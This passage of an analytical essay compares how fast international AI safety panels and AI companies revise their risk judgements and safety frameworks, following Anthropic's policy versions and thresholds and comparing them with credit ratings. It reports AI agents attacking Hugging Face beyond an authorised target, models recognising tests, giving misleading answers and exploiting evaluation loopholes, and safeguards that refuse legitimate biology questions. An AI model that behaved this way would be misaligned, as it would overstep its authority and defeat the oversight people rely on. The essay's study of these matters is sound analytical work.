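The biggest uncertainty is still how much practical barriers prevent people from making a weapon. Even with good instructions, a person has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. According to the February 2026 report, the effect of these barriers remained difficult to assess.

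The wording also depended on who signed it. The October Key Update said AI systems "could soon" help users develop biological weapons. The same day, Bengio and two colleagues, who had led the work on both texts, wrote in their own names that models with advanced scientific capabilities "could now assist" in developing them. They may not have intended a difference, but changing "soon" to "now" turns a forecast into a finding.

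### Cyberattack

The evidence on cyberattacks came increasingly from the activity of real criminals and spies, as well as from tests. By January 2025, AI systems had found and exploited some software flaws by themselves, and one had discovered a previously unknown flaw in widely used software with human help. State-sponsored hackers were exploring how to use AI to survey their targets. By October 2025, AI companies were reporting that criminal and state-linked groups used the companies' models to analyse known flaws and write code for hacking tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated a 95% or higher chance that AI would make cyberattacks more effective by 2027.

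Bengio, Clare and Prunkl also cite a study in which the best models' first-attempt success rate at turning known flaws into working attacks rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. This is another change in substance, and they reported it within the year.

The February 2026 executive summary dropped a qualification from one result. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI system found 77% of the "synthetic" flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code from real programs. The summary says that an AI agent found 77% of "the vulnerabilities present in real software", so a reader could easily think that AI had found three-quarters of the mistakes programmers had left behind. This is a small example of the drift towards the severe end that Galiani and colleagues measured in climate summaries.

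Other statements proved too mild within months. An October 2025 report said that AI was still poor at carrying out a whole cyberattack without human guidance, and that the main threat in the near term was people working with AI. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more has remained "unclear" throughout the reports. Both sides can use a tool that finds software flaws, because defenders can repair the flaws that attackers would exploit. Evidence about capability has become much better over two years but hasn't settled the question, and a government probably needs that answer more than it needs another measure of hacking ability.

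### Loss of human control

The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024, judged that AI lacked the abilities needed to cause loss of control. This central judgement was the same in February 2026, and only its presentation had changed. The January 2025 edition called loss of control a "hypothetical" future scenario and reported a "broad consensus" that current AI couldn't cause it. The corresponding summary in the February 2026 edition uses neither phrase and adds that AI is improving in relevant areas.

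Most of the new evidence in this period was about the reliability of tests. In October 2025 the team described a small number of studies in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and gave misleading answers. Four months later, it reported that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers might miss dangerous abilities. This should have made the team less confident that current systems lacked those abilities, since that conclusion depends partly on tests. But the summary states the conclusion as confidently as before.

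In July 2026 the UN panel wrote that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions," in a passage quoted by Rudaw, and added that evidence of such cases was accumulating. This doesn't contradict the February judgement, because an AI system may sometimes disobey and still be far from able to escape human control permanently.

The September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded to a real case. In the panel's press release, Bengio said three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

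The UN panel also used a broader definition of loss of control. For Bengio and colleagues, the term means that there is "no clear path to regaining control". The panel's definition covers any situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's agents come much closer to meeting the panel's definition than the earlier one, because people eventually stopped them. Part of the difference between the February and September judgements, which may look like a complete reversal, therefore comes from the definitions.

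### Do the writers revise only towards alarm?

Across the four subjects, the wording either showed more concern or stayed roughly the same. Repeated revisions in the same direction can be a sign of underreaction to new evidence. But better models caused most of the changes, so the four subjects aren't independent evidence of underreaction.

The reports' findings on jobs suggest that reassuring evidence also leads to revisions, although one case can't rule out a bias towards alarm. The January 2025 report warned that many people could lose their current jobs, but that new jobs might make up for the losses. The October 2025 report found little effect on total employment or wages. The February 2026 report found no effect on overall employment, with some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

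Changes in scope complicate comparisons of the reports' overall tone. The February 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most advanced AI. Many of the dropped subjects were well-documented harms, so severe and uncertain risks make up a larger share of what remains, even where the writers' views of those risks haven't changed.

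### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 report gives the name "evidence dilemma" to the choice governments face between acting too early and waiting too long. It warns that a sudden jump in AI abilities could make a risk impossible to reduce. The February 2026 edition adds that early measures could be harmful as well as ineffective.

Old evidence makes waiting more dangerous than it appears. Suppose a government reads an annual report just before the next one comes out, when the evidence is 14 months old, and then needs a year to put a safeguard in place. The evidence will be 26 months old when the safeguard takes effect. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete will have doubled 3.7 to 6.5 times, making them 13 to 90 times as long as those the government read about. If the government starts on the day the report is published, they will be only 4 to 11 times as long.

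Governments can ease the dilemma by deciding in advance what they will do when certain evidence appears. The January 2025 report describes two such rules. Under the first, new evidence of danger triggers stronger safeguards. Under the second, a developer must provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. If tests are poor and nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, the developer can release it under the first rule but not under the second.

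The dilemma is about action, so it's a weak excuse for delaying an assessment. A panel can publish its best judgement on thin evidence, say how thin the evidence is, and revise the judgement later. The panel may lose some credibility if the judgement turns out to be wrong, but publishing it doesn't commit anyone to an expensive policy.

On its web page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the danger of waiting but doesn't mention that early action can fail. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at the launch, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That advice makes sense for irreversible harms, but it is a policy recommendation and doesn't follow from the evidence alone.

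### Too cautious, or ahead of the evidence?

Bengio himself makes the most forceful case that these texts are too cautious. Two days after the UN panel published its September brief, he said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human". He also said that companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions". The brief is much calmer and treats neglected cybersecurity as the default interpretation.

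A group's agreed text often changes less than its most worried member would like. But Bengio was already among the more worried AI researchers before the incident, so the gap may reflect different starting points more than slow updating by the panel. A speaker at the Security Council is also trying to persuade governments to act, which a scientific brief is not meant to do.

The October 2025 Key Update supports people who think the risk claims go beyond the evidence, because it reports failures that make AI systems seem unlikely to escape human control. The best AI agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation and 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm. On open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. One study found that reasoning models' scores could fall by up to 65% when researchers rephrased the questions.

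That argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. METR's time horizon has since grown about 17-fold, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could cause trouble outside a laboratory. The sceptics have a stronger case on biological weapons, where nobody has shown how much AI helps a novice with the practical work.

Other critics think the UN panel focuses on the wrong problem. The panel's definition of AI follows earlier ones from the OECD and the EU, but Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that its changes obscure the role of the people who build AI even more than those definitions did. Salvaggio considers the report's statement that "design and deployment decisions" are the main causes of harm sensible, but thinks the definition undermines it. Salvaggio also thinks the panel took a political position by trying to sound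 neutral.

Tucker and colleagues, who made a similar complaint about the September brief, also object that outsiders can see little of how the panel works. If the panel published its members' differing views, as the interim Safety Report did in 2024, readers could at least see whether any of the 40 members agree with these critics.

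## How quickly do AI companies revise their risk judgements and safety frameworks?

AI companies see the evidence about their own models before any international panel does, and they can publish a new judgement without anyone else's agreement. But because that judgement can oblige them to delay a product or tighten security at their own expense, they may be slow to declare a danger even when they notice it quickly.

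### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These included classifiers that look for dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had been able to rule out that earlier models could help a novice make a biological weapon. It could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, though it hadn't concluded that the model could do so.

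OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards after the model reached an early-warning level, which Google DeepMind sets below its actual threshold to leave time for more tests. The three decisions came within about ten weeks. The companies read the same studies and watch each other's releases, so the decisions aren't independent findings.

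Anthropic added this standard to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, seven months before the company needed it. The policy originally relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced these tests in October 2024 with a requirement to make a positive case that each model was "sufficiently far" from the danger thresholds. If Anthropic can't make that case, it has to act.

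In the earlier example, the estimated probability of danger rises from 10% to 31%, 64% and then 88% over three findings. An institution that acts only when it is 80% sure of danger would act on the third finding, while one that acts unless it is 80% sure of safety would act on the first. If a company releases a model every four months and gets one such finding with each release, the second standard makes it act eight months earlier. The company acts sooner even though its beliefs are the same, and change at the same speed, under both standards.

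This standard produces more false alarms. If the probability of danger is 31%, about seven in ten such decisions guard against a danger that isn't there, and the model may refuse to answer biologists' legitimate questions. The standard can also make a company act because its tests have become less informative. If a model gets full marks on every biology test, the company can no longer use those tests to show that the model falls short of the threshold. Adding safeguards is a sensible response to this uncertainty, but an outsider who takes them as proof of danger will overreact.

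Companies don't apply this standard to every threshold. Anthropic has a higher threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, an article on gentic.news, notes that Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model extra protections without judging that it had crossed this threshold. The article argues that the burden of evidence is lopsided, because anyone claiming that a model has crossed the threshold must show that it comes close to developing a weapon from start to finish. If so, Anthropic's formal judgement would tend towards a lower estimate of risk even when the company acts cautiously.

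Precautions can also fail without a company noticing, which delays any update to its risk judgements. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It then raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

### The threshold for automated AI research

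Anthropic's framework also covers the danger that AI will take over AI research, so that abilities improve faster than people can assess them. The company added a threshold for this in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model reaches the lower level if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and the higher level if it can dramatically accelerate AI progress.

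On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. In biology, a similar doubt had been enough to trigger new safeguards. This time Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models more capable than Opus 4.5.

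Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both levels with a single threshold, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic had previously defined the higher level this way. Anthropic also dropped its commitment that, once a model crossed the lower level, it would produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

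A full rewrite of the policy takes longer than two weeks, so Anthropic probably didn't replace the threshold because of the February announcement. The lower level may also have been a poor guide to danger, since a company could automate its most junior research jobs without speeding up progress much. Still, outsiders can no longer learn when Anthropic's models crossed the lower level, which was becoming very hard to rule out.

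Anthropic has revised the new threshold twice.

| Date | What would count as crossing |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same idea, with "progress" meaning overall AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further; or models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost |

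The April clarification matters more than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, so capabilities grow by a factor of 9. Two such years of progress in one would mean a factor of 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient (3 × 3 × 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

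*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much research labour a company would need to make algorithms improve three times as fast with the same computing power. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and progress in algorithms grows with the square root of each, the company would need nine times as much labour (3²). Cotra puts the range at about four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten by now because the easiest discoveries are made first. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive would therefore have crossed the February threshold on one reading, but been far short of it on the reading Anthropic chose.

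In July Anthropic ruled out another reading of the threshold. If AI progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, but the tools keep it at its old speed, then they are doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

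Both clarifications made the threshold harder to reach, as one would expect from a company reluctant to declare it met. But both are reasonable, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement, not a steady rate of progress. The July version also lets Anthropic declare the threshold met based on what it "expects", before it has observed a doubling.

### From "less than two" to "met" in 88 days

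Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. In the first, published in February 2026, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR reviewed that argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and thought the report didn't adequately support the conclusion, though the conclusion could still have been right.

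In the next report, on 14 August, Anthropic said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next through the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

| Date | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had already missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
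| 9 November | Its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A prospectus is a slightly odd place for a company to disclose that it has crossed one of its most serious safety thresholds, but companies have good reason to be frank there because investors can sue them for concealing risks.

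METR thinks the declaration may have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated that the figures in the unredacted report imply an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic could accurately call this "less than a factor of 2", but nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. If the uncertainty was as wide as in METR's October estimate, where neither 1.3 nor 3 would have been surprising, there was nearly an even chance that the true figure was above 2.

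If Anthropic had demanded proof of safety, as it did for biology in 2025, it would have treated the threshold as crossed in August. It declared the threshold met 118 days after 15 July. But according to Zinner, most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved lean towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by then. If they are right, the delay was shorter or there was none.

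Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted evidence, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models and based its own decision on that kind of forecast.

### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic has also changed the rules it uses to judge models, and has done so eight times since 2023.

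| Version | In force from | Main changes | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Full tests less often; no preset tests; new AI research threshold | Rushed testing, outdated methods, new concerns |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two levels for AI research | Clarity |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard | New analysis of the threat |
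| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No pause commitment; first Risk Reports and safety roadmap | Competition |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New wording for the AI research threshold | Unclear wording |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the company's oversight trust to request outside review | None given |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel weapons | Poor fit with the danger |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New wording for the AI research threshold; earlier evidence cut-off for Risk Reports | Unclear wording, late changes to reports |

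Few of these revisions respond to evidence that AI has become more dangerous. Anthropic most often says that a rule was unclear, too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing. For example, version 1.0 required it to test models with a safety margin of six times the computing power. It dropped the requirement in 2024 because the science of testing couldn't support such precise predictions. The number of revisions is therefore a poor measure of how quickly Anthropic updates on risk.

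When Anthropic did cite a new view of the danger, it made some rules stricter and others looser. In 2024 it added the threshold for AI research, but the same version stopped automatically requiring ASL-3 safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive without human help. Reaching that level would instead prompt more tests and faster preparation. The 2026 threshold for novel weapons is broader in one way and narrower in another. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" a team make weapons far worse than COVID-19. The new wording includes weapons as bad as COVID-19, but the AI has to be able to stand in for scarce world-class experts.

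Version 1.0 required Anthropic to run full tests after every three months of improvements to a model, and in 2024 Anthropic extended this to six because of the workload. It said that the shorter interval made teams test often instead of testing well, and it had just missed a deadline by three days. Two careful tests a year may well be more useful than four rushed ones, but test results now go out of date much faster than they did in 2024. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. However, Anthropic also had to retest after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which would usually trigger tests of a large new model sooner.

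Version 2.2 is harder to judge because of its timing. It came into force eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards, and it made the security part of ASL-3 easier to meet. The standard had never required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they would be more likely to get one by bypassing its filters than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That is a decent argument, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, before Anthropic had to meet the standard.

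### Risk Reports as a faster cycle

Version 3.0 introduced a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Since July 2026, each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. The August report used the full 30 days, with an evidence cut-off of 15 July. The evidence in one report is therefore at most about seven months old when the next appears, half the maximum for the *International AI Safety Report*. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, they grow about fourfold in seven months.

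The reports also cover models that the public can't use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says Anthropic revealed in the August report that it had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5. An outside panel relying only on released products would have underestimated what Anthropic's AI could do.

Outside its regular reporting cycle, Anthropic must analyse the risks of any new model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has analysed publicly. It must do so within 30 days if it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Smith's *Anthropic May Have Violated Its Own RSP* relays an allegation from the forum LessWrong that Anthropic broke an earlier form of this rule. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partner companies weeks before announcing it publicly and allegedly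 didn't publish the required discussion of how the model affected its risk analysis. Anthropic said that it "refined" its approach to off-cycle updates in May 2026, but didn't mention a breach.

More frequent reports are less useful if objections don't change them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, complains in a commentary on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

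### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025, which reduced four risk levels to two, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a "High" model, and must also have them during development for a "Critical" one. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Its thresholds, called critical capability levels, work similarly.

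| By the end of September 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions published | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI that manipulates people | No threshold | Dropped in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 |
| Could relax safeguards if rivals lacked them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic revised its framework most often, but it also wrote the most detailed one, and detailed rules need more repairs.

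OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions on manipulation. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category in its framework and left it to other policies, such as its terms of use. Five months later Google DeepMind added a level to its framework for AI that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Both companies could read the same research, so at most one of them can have responded to it correctly, unless OpenAI's other policies do address the danger. A company can drop a risk from its framework because it now handles that risk elsewhere, and outsiders will find this hard to distinguish from a change of mind about the risk.

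By spring 2025, all three companies had said they could loosen their safety commitments if competitors were less careful. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it said so publicly and stayed more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic included its clause in a footnote, which Williams and Freund report applied only to an "extreme emergency" in 2023 but was extended in 2024 to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

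### Do costly thresholds discourage companies from declaring them?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, defends the rewrite partly by arguing that the old rules distorted the company's judgement. Under those rules, crossing a high threshold would have required extremely expensive safeguards or a pause. According to Williams and Freund's summary of the argument, this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one, which could have misled the public about the risk.

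The earlier formula for blame applies here too, if we replace blame for a false alarm with the harm from a needless declaration, and blame for a miss with the harm from staying silent about a real danger. If a needless pause is nine times as bad as a mistaken silence, the company will wait until it is 90% sure the danger is real. If declaring obliges it only to write a report and tighten some monitoring, and doing so needlessly is a third as bad as a mistaken silence, it will declare at 25%.

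Anthropic's record gives this argument moderate support. Nine months after it made the consequences of meeting the AI research threshold less burdensome, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast. No current model had met it yet, so a company looking for excuses would have waited. But the evidence of acceleration was much stronger in November than in February, so Anthropic might have made the declaration under the old rules as well. It also activated the burdensome ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 while unsure whether it needed them, which the incentive alone doesn't explain.

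A declaration with less demanding consequences also achieves less, which the formula leaves out. At the AI research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to check it for threats, to test its models systematically for misaligned goals, and to run ambitious security projects. It had at least one of these measures ready before the declaration. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), on 6 October, five weeks before the declaration and almost three months ahead of schedule, the company reached its goal of finding ways around its own filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. But for the stronger measures it thinks the whole industry needs, such as security against the most capable governments, Anthropic says only that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

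The incentive also remains. A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", and if Anthropic heavily redacts a Risk Report on such a model, it must submit the full version to an outside reviewer. Anthropic still writes the definition, makes the measurements and decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

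Until 2026 Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on every developer. If one careful company stopped while the others continued, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

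Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A board member, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, wrote that the new approach was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had himself tied to his ship's mast because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. Critics see competitive pressure as a similar temptation, and think a commitment that gives way to it is useless.

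Defenders can point out that the footnote always allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards in response to careless rivals, so the promise was never unconditional. Williams and Freund accept this, but say that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it. They were negative about the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. In their view, Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third option, because a company relying on the clause would be tempted to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't.

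Their most useful observation is that Anthropic changed its default. Under the old policy, it started from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals didn't keep up. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would lead to the same conduct if everyone knew exactly what competitors were doing, but when nobody is sure, the new default favours carrying on where the old one favoured caution.

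The critics are right that this was a real loss, whatever the footnote allowed, because people tend to trust commitments for their stability as well as their content. It is also a clear case of a company loosening a rule while its judgement of the risk grew more worried. Anthropic weakened the pause commitment in the same month that it said its models were getting harder to clear.

Anthropic has since acted more cautiously than its rules require. In 2026 it withheld one model from general release and stated that the decision "does not stem from" its Responsible Scaling Policy (quoted by a reader of the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep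 up. Supporters of the rewritten policy can say that a company doesn't need a binding rule to hold back. Critics can reply that the pause covers release, not development, and that Anthropic can end it at any time.

### After the July 2026 incident

By the autumn OpenAI had started testing new models for the failure behind the Hugging Face attack, namely going beyond an authorised target. Its 2025 framework had thresholds for hacking ability but none for AI that undermines safeguards, which it treated as a subject for research. In the September 2025 revision of its framework, ten months before the attack, Google DeepMind had already described how it would approach models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

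Anthropic made several changes in the months after the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk from misaligned models rated "low", up from "very low" in February | Judgement |
| Autumn | Outside evaluators start working inside the company | Conduct |
| 19 October | Plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 | Planned rule |
| 10 November | AI research threshold declared met | Judgement |
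| 30 November | Pause in the general release of new advanced models | Conduct |

Anthropic's August rating wasn't a response to the attack, so there is little evidence here of one company learning from another's accident. Anthropic had already called the risk "low" when it assessed Mythos 5, one of the models that the August report covers, and the report's evidence cut-off was 15 July. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk "very low" for models from the summer of 2025, so the rating took about a year to move one step on a coarse scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make even the new rating too mild.

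The later changes seem to have more to do with the speed of AI progress. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes the October plan as extending existing policies on dangerous models to cover the speed of research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a similar reason for wanting to slow down. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants laws that require evaluators inside companies and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Cotra regards METR's findings on acceleration as a much bigger update about AI risk than the Hugging Face attack.

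How much the attack should have changed Anthropic's views depends on its cause. If it came from training methods that all the leading companies share, it was almost as informative about Anthropic's models as about OpenAI's. If it came mainly from poor security at OpenAI, Anthropic had less to learn from it.

The attack exposed a gap in Anthropic's framework, which had never made hacking a full risk category, though earlier versions listed it as an ability under assessment. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed even those references, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company. They suggest that Anthropic may have decided cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Mowshowitz understands that argument but finds it odd, "even now", that the August report left hacking out of its main threats. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the framework's 8 July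 version as current.

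## When is it better for an assessment to change slowly?

Anthropic revised its safety framework eight times in under three years, and some of its critics wish it had left certain rules unchanged. Updating quickly isn't always good, but most of the reasons for stability apply to an institution's rules and conduct, and only one applies to its judgement of the danger.

### The case for stability

An assessment should change slowly when the evidence is noisy. An institution that follows every new finding will also follow the bad ones, so its assessment should move only part of the way toward each finding (a gain below 1).

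A stable assessment also lets other people plan. A government may need years to train inspectors or build a secure testing site. If a panel rated a risk high in January, low in June and high again in December, a government that responded each time would hire inspectors, dismiss them and hire them again. It might then reasonably stop listening to the panel.

A slow institution is also harder to lobby. If a panel reopens its conclusions every month, a company with money at stake has twelve chances a year to change them. It can do so without lying, for example by running ten tests and submitting only the three with reassuring results.

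Finally, a commitment is useful mainly because other people act on it before it is tested. Employees join a company, and rivals hold back, because they expect it to keep its word. If the company can rewrite the commitment as soon as it becomes hard to keep, employees and rivals should treat it as only a forecast of what the company will do. Critics made this complaint when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

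The arguments about planning, lobbying and commitments are strong, but none of them requires an institution to publish an estimate it no longer believes. It could revise the estimate every week and still change its rules only once every two years.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating agency grades borrowers by how likely they are to default. The agencies change their ratings slowly on purpose. Cantor and Mann (2006), in *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability*, explain why their employer, Moody's, does so. Many investment funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain rating. If Moody's downgrades a bond below that threshold, some fund managers have to sell it. If Moody's reverses the downgrade a month later, those managers will have paid trading costs to sell the bond and must pay them again to buy it back.

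To measure the trade-off, Cantor and Mann compared Moody's ratings of 2,820 companies between 1999 and 2005 with ratings from a model that follows share prices. They scored accuracy by how well each system ranked companies that defaulted within a year below those that didn't. A random ranking scores 0% and a perfect one 100%.

| Rating system | Accuracy over one year | Ratings that stay the same for a year |
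|---|---|---|
| Share-price model | 84.6% | 13.7% |
| Moody's | Just over 80% | Just over 78% |

Moody's accepted about four points less accuracy in exchange for ratings that were nearly six times as likely to stay unchanged for the year. That tradeoff suits a fund manager who has to trade after each change, but not somebody who only wants to know which companies are in trouble.

Cantor and Mann then tried two ways to make the model's ratings steadier. One was to change a rating only if it was several notches out of line with the model, and the other was to change it only if the gap had lasted several months. Requiring a large gap worked better at every level of accuracy, and adding a duration requirement to it didn't help. An institution that wants fewer revisions should therefore probably skip small ones rather than delay large ones.

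Moody's was assessing its own product in that comparison, and the companies it rates pay it. Two academics, Altman and Rijken (2005), were less flattering about its competitor Standard & Poor's in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness*. They found that the agency's ratings from 1981 to 2001 fitted a simple rule. The agency ignores temporary swings in a company's finances and leaves a rating unchanged until it is about 1.8 notches out of line. It then closes 70% of the gap for a downgrade and 60% for an upgrade.

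Under this rule, about 5.6% of ratings change in a given quarter, rather than the 27% that would change without the 1.8-notch threshold and the partial moves. The rule delayed the agency's downgrades by about six months and its upgrades by nine, compared with a model that reacts at once. Smoothing lowered accuracy over one year by 8 points, and the agency's better information made up for only 2 of them. Over six years, however, the agency was about a point more accurate than the model.

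Slow ratings do well over long horizons because some changes in a company's finances are temporary. A bad year is often followed by a better one, so an agency that ignores part of the bad year often turns out to be right. AI capabilities haven't had such a cycle. Models have improved in nearly every year on record, and an institution that waited for the improvement to reverse would have fallen behind. Slow updating may better suit other parts of an AI assessment, such as the number of incidents, which can jump in one quarter by chance.

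Because the agency moves only part of the way, its ratings moved about another 0.3 notches in the same direction in the two years after an upgrade or downgrade. By Nordhaus's test, this is underreaction, but the agency does it deliberately. Holding back bad news also carries risks. *Rating Through-the-Cycle* (Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher, 2013) found that smoothed ratings are more stable at first but prone to sudden large drops, and that they predict defaults less well.

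Investors may not want this much stability. In one survey that Altman and Rijken cite, 70% of respondents said ratings should reflect recent changes in risk even if the agency would probably reverse the rating change within a year. But when Moody's considered reacting faster in 2002, it held more than 35 meetings with investors, regulators and the companies it rates, and concluded that the market preferred stable ratings. The rated companies' involvement weakens the argument that slowness protects an institution from lobbying, because a company that expects a downgrade would want the agency to take its time, as would an AI developer facing a higher risk rating.

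Agencies also worry about their reputations. Altman and Rijken summarise the attitude as "it is better to be late and right, than fast and wrong". That attitude doesn't account for the cost to people who relied on the old rating in the meantime.

### Hurricane tracks and public trust

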